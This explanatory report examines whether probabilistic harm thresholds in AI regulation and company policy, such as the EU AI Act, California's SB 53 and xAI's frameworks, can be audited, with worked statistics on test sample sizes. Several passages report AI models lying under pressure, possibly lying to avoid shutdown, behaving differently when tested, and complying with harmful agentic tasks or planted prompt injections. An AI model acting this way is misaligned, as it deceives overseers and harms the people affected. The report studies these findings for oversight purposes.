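# Can probabilistic harm thresholds in AI regulation be audited?

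## What is a probabilistic harm threshold, and what must it specify?

A probabilistic harm threshold is a limit on acceptable risk stated as a probability or rate of a defined harmful event. Older safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, have used these limits for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites both figures and was the first full argument about whether AI should have similar limits. Some AI standards, company policies and regulatory proposals now include probabilistic thresholds, such as a maximum share of harmful answers from a chatbot or a maximum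 yearly chance of catastrophe.

A developer's claim that its system is under the limit is more credible if an external auditor, meaning a person or body independent of the developer, can check it against evidence and report a conclusion. Whether an auditor can do this depends heavily on how the limit was written.

### Risk, harm rates and thresholds

In most of this literature, and in the EU's AI Act, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that "combined" can be read in different ways. The usual reading is expected harm, which is the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its severity, summed over all events. By that measure, a one-in-100 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths equals a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ten million deaths, since both come to ten expected deaths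 a year. Many people would refuse to treat the two alike, and Dutch nuclear regulators also treat them differently. The probability they permit falls with the square of the death toll, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely.

A harm rate is a simpler quantity, the share of trials (answers, conversations, hours of operation) in which the defined harmful event occurs. The event's definition already includes severity, so an auditor only has to measure how often the event occurs.

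An output threshold limits how often a system produces a harmful output. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose one in general form: a public authority would fix an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the domain of inputs, ε, in which the system operates. A catastrophe threshold limits the probability that a system contributes to large-scale harm in the world over a stated period. Koessler and colleagues give a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause some amount of economic damage must not rise by more than so many percentage points. (They call any limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a "risk threshold", and most policy writers have followed them.)

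Most AI companies have instead adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards and don't specify a probability of harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A model with that ability could still never hurt anyone if it had good safeguards.

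### What a checkable limit has to settle

If a rule allows a chatbot one harmful answer per million, and the chatbot gives a billion answers a day, the rule permits 1,000 harmful answers a day, or 365,000 a year. At that rate, a person who receives ten answers a day would have about a 0.36 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer in a year, assuming they occur at random. The chance that the service as a whole gives at least one in a year is practically 100 percent.

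If each answer independently has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even at one in a billion per answer, a service that gives a billion answers a day has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer on any given day. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about the AI Act. They note that the chance of harm from one interaction is usually low, that the chance of harm from at least one interaction during the year is much higher, and that the Act does not specify which probability counts. A limit must therefore specify the unit of exposure, such as the answer, user, hour or year.

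OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07 percent of users active in a given week and in 0.01 percent of messages. These figures measure distress among users rather than harmful answers, but a similar gap would arise for harmful answers. A developer free to choose between the two units could therefore change its reported rate by roughly a factor of seven without changing the model.

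A threshold must define the harmful event and specify who judges whether it has occurred. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations, and the experts agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Agreement on ordinary answers would surely be higher, but the harmful answers are found in hard cases like these. If two judges each flag 20 answers out of 1,000 and have 12 in common, the harm rate is 2.8 percent when one flag is enough and 1.2 percent when both must agree. Under a 2 percent limit, the system would fail by the first rule and pass by the second.

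A threshold must also specify the conditions of use, meaning the mix of users, requests, tools and attacks that a deployed system meets. OpenAI's automated graders scored its updated model as compliant 91 percent of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company chose these conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the result does not imply a 9 percent harm rate. If a limit gives a percentage but no population of requests, the developer can meet almost any percentage by choosing a suitable test set.

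A test covers only a sample, so the limit must also state the confidence level required of the result. The usual measure is the upper confidence bound, which is the highest harm rate still compatible with the test results at that level, typically 95 percent. Without such a requirement, a provider could treat the observed frequency as the probability. Gasiola and colleagues point out that such a provider does best by collecting little data, because a harm that never appeared in the sample is then assigned a probability of zero. They call this opportunism "risk hacking".

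Along with a confidence level, a threshold must specify whether the remaining uncertainty counts for or against the system. With a limit of 1 percent and a test of 3,000 answers, 30 harmful answers would put the measured rate exactly at the limit. The system can give about 20 harmful answers and still pass if the 95 percent upper confidence bound must be below the limit, 30 if only the measured rate must meet it, and about 39 if regulators act only once the lower bound exceeds it. A system whose true rate is exactly 1 percent would pass fewer than one time in 20 under the strictest of these rules and about 19 times in 20 under the laxest. False passes, which certify systems whose true harm rate is above the limit, therefore become more common as the rule gets laxer.

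Measurement science has long had names for these choices. The OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) is an international guide to deciding whether a measured item, such as a waste water sample, meets a limit. It distinguishes "simple acceptance" from "guarded acceptance", where an item passes only if it clears the limit by a margin, and "guarded rejection", where an item fails only if it misses the limit by a margin. It also distinguishes the consumer's risk (that a bad item passes) from the producer's risk (that a good item fails). AI rules could use these terms unchanged.

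A fully specified output threshold might require that, in each calendar quarter, fewer than one in 100,000 answers to users of the public app contain self-harm instructions that at least two of three independent clinicians consider usable. The auditor would draw a random sample of real answers, and the developer would have to show that the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate is below the limit. This wording is clumsier than "one in 100,000", but two auditors who read it would at least be looking for the same thing.

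Catastrophe thresholds need more. Koessler and colleagues go through the choices:

- **Scope.** The more scenarios a limit covers, the looser it can be. US launch regulators once allowed 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all of them together, which is nearly the same total.
- **Time and place.** Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, yet a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would fall outside the window. Territory probably has to be the whole world.
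- **Causation.** The minimum is that the harm would not have happened but for the model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might stop at direct effects, which would take in attacks by malicious users and leave out workers displaced by AI.
- **Baseline.** Cyberattacks happen anyway, so the limit should usually apply to the increase that AI causes, in absolute terms. It is much less clear whether the baseline is a world without AI or a world that already has competitors' models in it. If the latter, each company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's.

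### Auditing a number and auditing a process

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of AI auditors into verification (checking whether a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it). The paper calls for auditors to do both, with deep access to non-public information.

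If a company claims a harm rate below one in a million, an auditor can check either the number or the process that produced it. To check the number, the auditor ideally draws a fresh sample of answers, appoints judges and computes a new upper confidence bound. To check the process, the auditor looks at how staff sampled the conversations, who graded them, what they left out, and whether they ran five tests and reported the best one. The two audits can give different results. A company might follow a documented method exactly and still report a rate that is far too low, because the method only sampled conversations in English. A clean process audit supports the conclusion that the company estimated its harm rate in a reasonable way, but not that the rate is below the limit, and a reader of the certificate may not notice the difference.

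The gap is wider when there are no past events to count. An estimate of catastrophe risk has to come from a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often an accident should occur by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it, or from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. An auditor can inspect the sources, the arithmetic and the choice of experts. But confirming the resulting number would require something like backtesting (comparing the number of bad outcomes a model predicted with the number that occurred), which needs data from actual catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may have to make their own risk estimates to verify a company's. Agreement between the two estimates would be reassuring, but it could result from shared mistaken assumptions.

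Audit conclusions also vary in how much assurance they give, and they can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception. They judge the upper two levels infeasible for now. They also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it and users change their habits. An audited harm rate therefore needs a date and a condition under which it expires.

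### The case for numerical limits and the case against

A limit on harm is attractive mainly because harm is what the public cares about. Training compute and model capabilities are proxies for harm, so a rule based on them can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let companies allocate safety effort consistently across cyber and biological risks, although they concede that risk estimates could achieve this without a limit. A numerical limit also lets developers find the cheapest way to meet it, whereas a list of required safeguards might lock in immature ones. Levy and Perl argue on legal grounds that the EU AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all require high-risk systems to be safe, but none defines acceptable risk numerically or specifies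 how to verify it. Some outside graders already push companies towards numbers. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include a fully quantitative risk tolerance, expressed as severity times probability.

Koessler and colleagues favour numerical limits in principle, but they call the poor state of risk estimation the main limitation. There have been few past incidents, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that aviation's limits rest on empirical data and well-understood failure modes, which AI lacks. The Forum represents the companies that such limits would bind, but independent researchers make much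 the same argument.

Another objection is that setting a threshold requires a value judgment about how many deaths are tolerable in exchange for what benefits, and existing practice gives little guidance. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues reply that AI companies already make this judgment implicitly every time they release a model. That seems right, and it is a reason to debate the judgment in public, but it does not make the resulting number easier to check.

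A limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding, once it has the estimate, that the estimated risk is acceptable. But the company also produces the estimate, so it has an incentive to keep the estimate below the limit, and the estimate is uncertain enough to give it some room to do so. The value of a numerical limit therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can check the estimate.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists in the autumn of 2024 and scored agreement from −2 to 2. Respondents agreed most strongly that external actors should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Support for making thresholds quantitative or semi-quantitative was much weaker (0.62), and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed. Respondents also agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay under a limit (1.44) and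 that reliable estimation methods do not exist (1.23). On whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, the average was 0.00. The survey never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they are.

The comparison with older industries came up again at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, where the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from aviation and nuclear power. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants warned against the analogy because frontier AI is new, general-purpose and constantly changing. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. That objection is fair in that a young industry can start writing limits before it has a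 long accident record, but it doesn't establish whether anyone could have verified those early limits. Participants also noted that a precise probability can conceal the value judgements inside it.

### Using the number to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company, or preferably a regulator, first defines a risk threshold. Analysts then build risk models, which trace the pathways from a model's capabilities to harm, and use them to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the threshold without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rely mainly on it because capabilities are easier to test than risk. The risk threshold should inform the capability threshold but not dictate it. Survey respondents gave this idea mild support (0.56), and those from the private sector were less supportive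 than other respondents of basing capability thresholds on risk.

Checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is relatively easy for an auditor, though not trivial. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) complain in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on internal proprietary tests that third parties cannot verify. The harder task is checking the claim that staying below the threshold keeps risk acceptable, because that claim still depends on the risk model.

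Anterola and colleagues attempted this derivation. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability of success and the damage per success. They do this with and without AI, then take the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, for a total of $20 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the total rises by $25 million to $45 million. The formula is transparent, and an auditor could ask for evidence for every term. For cybercrime, though, the only firm figure they found was an estimate of global damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their parameter values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any number.

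## Which AI rules and company policies state numerical limits?

Numerical limits on harm are rare in AI law and company policy. The clearest exception is China's standard for generative AI, which caps the share of harmful answers in a test sample. The EU requires some developers to test their systems against probabilistic thresholds, but the developers choose the numbers. California law defines a catastrophe by its casualties and cost, but describes its likelihood only in words. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, set two numerical limits in 2025 and dropped both in its June 2026 framework.

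### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit, to run a risk management system. In the official text, which the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives as amended to July 2026, paragraph 5 requires providers to reduce risk until the residual risk (what remains after their safety measures) "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. Paragraph 8 requires them to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose" before it reaches the market.

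Neither paragraph contains a number or specifies who judges. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", and paragraph 8 does not require the threshold to be a limit on harm. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool decides in advance that the tool must agree with human recruiters on at least 90 percent of past applications. The provider could argue that this metric and its probabilistic threshold suit the tool's purpose. But the tool could meet the threshold and still reject every applicant over 60, if they submitted less than 10 percent of the applications.

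Article 9 provides some of what a checkable limit needs. It partly covers the conditions of use, since providers must consider both the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It also requires thresholds to be defined "prior" to testing, so an auditor can compare the date of the threshold with the date of the test. The provider still chooses the unit of exposure, the judge and the confidence level. Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. On a literal reading, a hazard that no redesign could fix falls outside the acceptability test, however likely it is.

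The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that fill in the details of the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are legally presumed to comply. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has almost the same sentence. This approach is reasonable because the draft covers every kind of high-risk system, and no single harm rate could suit both a credit score and a surgical robot.

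Under this draft, providers would need criteria for individual residual risks, criteria for the overall risk, and a written test plan in their risk management file. Statistics are optional. According to one note, a test report "may contain statistical analysis", and another note allows performance findings to be qualitative. An auditor could therefore check the process fairly easily, but could check a number only if the provider had chosen to write one down. The draft is for public comment, so its wording may still change. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German comment period as 11 September to 11 November 2026.

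None of this binds providers yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The Commission had wanted these dates to depend on when standards were available, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the final deal dropped this condition. If the standards are late, providers will have to choose their thresholds without them.

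### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Different articles of the Act cover the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a voluntary code gives their providers one way to comply. In a statement published with the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* by the European Commission, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

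Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), each company that signs sets its own criteria for acceptable "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It may release a model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. The criteria must include risk tiers that are "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", with at least one tier that the model has not reached. Companies may add risk estimates to these capability thresholds but don't have to. They must also justify how using the tiers keeps risk acceptable, which is the claim that auditors will find hardest to check.

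The Code comes closest to a number in a separate step, where companies estimate the probability and severity of each risk. One permitted format is "X-Y%" multiplied by "X-Y EUR damage", where the company fills in the numbers. Another is "probability: unlikely" multiplied by "impact: high", and a company may also use a single word such as "moderate". No evidence could show that "unlikely" was wrong, because one company may use it to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000.

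Companies must also apply a safety margin to allow for abilities the tests didn't reveal, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that users get around. This resembles guarded acceptance in measurement science, but measurement scientists can calculate their margin from the instrument's error. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and an auditor can't calculate its size when the limit is stated in words and the test results are percentages.

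The Code deals with the expiry of a company's justification better than many numerical limits do. Before release, each company must report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, if a company lists "users gain the ability to fine-tune the model", an auditor can check a year later whether users can now do so.

### US law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level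 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The severity half of this definition is precise enough that investigators could check it after an incident by counting the casualties and adding up the damage. But the definition doesn't state how likely a harm must be to count as material. Lawyers could argue that a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 60 deaths (0.06 expected deaths a year) and a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths (ten expected deaths a year) are both material, or that neither is. The definition also lacks a time period, and it sets no baseline, so an auditor would not know whether to count only the risk that the model adds to a world that already has many similar models.

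The definition is narrower than it first appears. If a criminal gang used a model to plan and run a cyberattack and steered it at every step, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because humans oversaw it, even if it caused $2 billion in damage. More importantly, the definition determines which risks a developer's framework must address, not how much risk the developer may take, so an auditor has no legal limit to check the developer against.

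The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a limit on risk. It barred developers from deploying a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The limit would have been hard to audit, because "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "material". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

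### xAI's two numerical limits

The AI evaluation group METR observed in a March 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), that xAI and the start-up Magic emphasised quantitative benchmarks in their policies far more than most developers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August, set two conditions for deploying a model, and the December framework repeated them.

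One condition concerned biological and chemical weapons. xAI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had built an internal set of harmless and restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and xAI committed to "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The other condition concerned loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when asked neutrally.

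Both are output thresholds with several elements that the EU and California texts lack: a number, a unit (one question) and a named test. An auditor with access to the model and the questions could repeat the measurement and find the company in breach. But the frameworks do not specify how many questions the biology and chemistry set contained, whether the testers tried to trick the model, who decided what counted as an answer, or what confidence level the result needed.

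The larger problem is that meeting either limit would show little about safety. If each restricted question has a 5 percent chance of getting an answer, a person who asks 20 has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker can raise that chance by trying more times. The limit also applied to the average over all restricted questions, although some are surely far more dangerous than others. A model could answer 49 of 1,000 questions and pass, even if all 49 were about making a virus more transmissible.

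The MASK limit was even looser, since a model that lied on 49 percent of the questions would have passed. xAI had released Grok 4 a month before it published the limit, and the company's later figures put that model's dishonesty rate at 43 percent, so xAI could meet the limit without improving the model. Dishonesty on a test is also a weak measure of the risk of losing control of a model, because a model could be honest in nearly every answer and still be dangerous if it lied only when that helped it avoid being shut down. xAI warned in the same document that a model may behave differently if it can recognise that it is being tested.

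xAI also kept the option of ignoring the results. The August framework describes thresholds that the company "may utilize", and both 2025 versions allow that the expected benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified. The example given is a model with dangerous hacking abilities that would help trusted defenders more than attackers. That is a sensible consideration, but a company that can waive its limit whenever it expects large enough benefits has not really committed to it.

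### How Grok 4.20 measured up

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April while the December framework was in force, shows how much a reader could verify. The model's dishonesty rate was 27 percent, comfortably under the limit of 50. That figure came from a modified version of MASK and covered only one of the two modes in which people can use the model. xAI did not report a rate for the mode in which several copies of Grok work together, because the test's instructions interfered with those given to each copy.

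The card gives no rate for restricted biology and chemistry questions, only the statement that a filter "refuses almost all direct requests" of this kind. The filter may well let through fewer than one in 20, but a reader cannot confirm that. The card does give a rate for a broader set of several thousand requests that break xAI's rules. The share that Grok answered was 0.00, or at most 0.02 when users tried to trick it. With rounding to two decimals, 0.00 on 3,000 requests could mean between 0 and 14 harmful answers.

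Grok's worst results came from tests that had no limit. On AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, Grok complied with 30 percent of the requests. Attempts to hijack Grok by planting text in the material it was working with succeeded 33 percent of the time. In xAI's automated audit, Grok cooperated with misuse 32 percent of the time when its operator's instructions encouraged it, up from 16 percent for Grok 4. A company that sets limits on only two tests can meet both limits while other measures of harm get worse.

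### What replaced the numbers

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, has no numerical limit. xAI now assesses whether risks "remain within acceptable levels", reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and adds a margin. The document does not describe any of those tiers. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new text follows the structure of the EU's Code of Practice closely, from the steps of risk analysis to the rule that xAI will proceed only if it determines that risks are acceptable.

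xAI gives no reason in the framework for dropping the numbers. The old limits were weak, and the new framework is broader, with harmful manipulation added to the risks it covers. The Code also allows companies to publish only a summary of their frameworks, so xAI may have given regulators measurable tiers that the public cannot see. For an outside auditor who works from public documents, though, the change is a loss. It was possible to show that xAI had exceeded a dishonesty rate of one in two, and it is very hard to show that a company has misjudged what is acceptable overall.

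In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The index covers far more than risk limits, so xAI's grade is not an assessment of this change specifically.

### How other developers define acceptable risk

Most leading developers have never publicly committed to a maximum harm rate. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, they usually compare test results with capability thresholds and estimate what a model can do rather than how much risk it creates. Google DeepMind, for instance, organises its policy around "critical capability levels". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes its approach as a set of processes that can adopt better risk management techniques "as they mature".

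OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. Two of its sentences on residual risk, including the one about reviewing risk tiers, also appear word for word in xAI's June framework. Unlike xAI, OpenAI describes its tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline helps auditors because competitors' later releases cannot shift it.

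OpenAI also specifies how to handle uncertainty, at least about capabilities. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. An auditor could check whether the company followed this rule in past cases.

The framework is much less specific about risk itself. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it does not publish what probability it would consider too high. Its summary of severe harm mentions more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and leaves out the serious injuries that California's definition counts. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels",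 but the framework does not define those levels.

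## How many tests show that a harm rate is below a limit?

When a rule sets a numerical limit on the harm rate, an auditor can calculate how many tests are needed to check compliance. If no test produces harm, that number is roughly three divided by the limit. Checking xAI's old limit of one in 20 on restricted questions would have taken 59 refusals in a row. Checking a limit of one harmful answer in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless answers in a row.

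### Clean tests and the rule of three

Suppose a system gives a harmful answer with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it gives no harmful answers in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system with a true harm rate of 1 percent, that chance is 37 percent after 100 tests and just under 5 percent after 299. So if 299 tests produce no harmful answers, either the true rate is below 1 percent or the result had less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring.

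For any other limit p, the number of tests n is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is very nearly −p, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n tests with no harm, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only rates above about 3 percent.

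| Limit on the harm rate | Tests needed if none is harmful | Tests needed if one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 474,385 |

These figures are for 95 percent confidence. A system that gives one harmful answer can still pass, but it needs 58 percent more tests than a system that gives none. With two harmful answers, showing that the harm rate is below 1 percent takes 628 tests.

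The figures come from the exact bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. After k harmful answers in n tests, the bound is the harm rate at which a system would produce k or fewer harmful answers in n tests only 5 percent of the time. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) uses this bound in a certification rule, under which the auditor passes the system only if the bound is no higher than the limit.

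The bound can be well above the measured rate. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 failures in 360 safety cases. That is a rate of 3.61 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval from 1.94 to 6.10 percent. A certification rule would use the one-sided bound, which is about 5.7 percent. A limit of 5 percent would therefore be above the measured rate but below the bound.

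### Passing unsafe systems and failing safe ones

The 95 percent confidence level controls only the chance that a system with a harm rate above the limit passes. A test that tolerates no harmful answers also fails many systems whose rate is below the limit. With a 1 percent limit and 299 tests, a system with a true rate of 0.5 percent passes only 22 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a system would need a true rate of about 0.017 percent, nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

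If the rule instead presumes that a system is within the limit unless tests show otherwise, a system would fail only if at least seven of the same 299 tests produced harmful answers. A system with twice the permitted harm rate would then pass about 60 percent of the time.

More tests reduce both errors. With about 1,940 tests and a maximum of 12 harmful answers, a system exactly at the 1 percent limit still passes only one time in 20, but a system at 0.5 percent now passes about four times in five. This is more than six times the minimum number of tests, but a developer with a safe system has good reason to pay for them.

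The 95 percent level is a convention. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) instead derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each error would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent equally likely. To justify release, the test results must make the lower rate 100 times as likely as the higher one. Each harmless answer raises those odds by only about half a percent, so it takes 915 in a row. For rates ten times lower it takes 9,204, and for rates 100 times lower it takes 92,097.

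But a system with the acceptable harm rate of 0.5 percent would give 915 harmless answers in a row only about 1 percent of the time. A regulator that required this result would reject nearly every such system. To avoid that, it would need a larger test that allowed some harmful answers.

Retesting also undermines the guarantee. A developer that fails will usually change something and try again, and deVadoss notes that the usual practice is to rerun the same test. If the true rate stays exactly at the limit despite the changes, ten attempts at 95 percent confidence give a 40 percent chance of at least one false pass. One remedy deVadoss analyses is to halve the permitted error with each attempt. For a 1 percent limit and no harmful answers, a pass then requires 368 tests on the first attempt, 437 on the second and 643 on the fifth. An auditor therefore needs to know how many times the developer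 has already tried, including any attempts with other auditors.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious 95 percent bounds can mislead when people use them in later calculations, and that analysts should instead state openly what they already believe and combine it with the data. For example, 299 clean tests give a bound of 1 percent. For a service that gives a billion answers a day, that would mean up to ten million harmful answers a day, which may be far more than anyone familiar with the system believes. The argument is good for a company estimating its own risk but weaker for an audit, because a developer allowed to start from a confident prior belief could pass with hardly any tests.

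### What public test suites can certify

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Seven have at least 299 items, so a run with no harmful responses could support a claim that the harm rate is below 1 percent. None has the 2,995 items needed for a limit of 0.1 percent, and for rare harms the suites are too small by a factor of a hundred or more.

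AdvBench, a popular set of 520 adversarial prompts, is typical. Zero harmful answers to all 520 would show only that the harm rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. A system with a true rate of 0.1 percent would give no harmful answers 59 percent of the time on AdvBench and 12 percent of the time on the suite with 2,100 items. If the limit were one in 10,000, an auditor who accepted a clean result as proof would wrongly pass the system each time this happened.

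Kaur considered only size when judging the suites adequate for harm rates near 1 percent. One of the eight, XSTest, is counted because of 250 safe prompts that measure whether a model refuses too much, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also found that benchmark prompts look little like ordinary user queries, so an upper bound on the harm rate for benchmark prompts may not hold for ordinary queries.

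Companies often claim that a new model is safer than the last one, and showing this takes even more tests. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The eight suites' chances of detecting that fall range from 15 to 59 percent.

Readers can do these calculations only if the developer publishes the number of tests and the number of harmful answers. Kaur checked nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result in the nine disclosures came with both exact counts.

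Reporting has improved since then, but not enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives margins of error for its main safety tests. For example, without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful requests, plus or minus 0.73 points. The table doesn't give the number of requests. Assuming they were independent, there were about 3,600 if the margin is a 95 percent interval, or about 950 if it is one standard error.

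The tables give no margin of error where a Claude model scored exactly 100 or 0 percent, probably because the usual formula for the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), equals zero when the observed rate s is 0 or 1. But readers most need a bound when a score is perfect. For example, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 100 percent of the multi-turn child safety conversations on claude.ai. If there were 300 conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, but if there were 30,000, it could be no higher than about 0.01 percent.

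Calculating proper margins of error takes almost no effort. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, produces them from a table of per-question results. When its developers reanalysed one public comparison of models, a third of the differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### Similar prompts and repeated answers

The numbers so far apply only if the tests are independent, and in practice they rarely are. Testers often write one template and generate many variants of it. A model that refuses the first variant will probably refuse the others, so the 25th adds little information.

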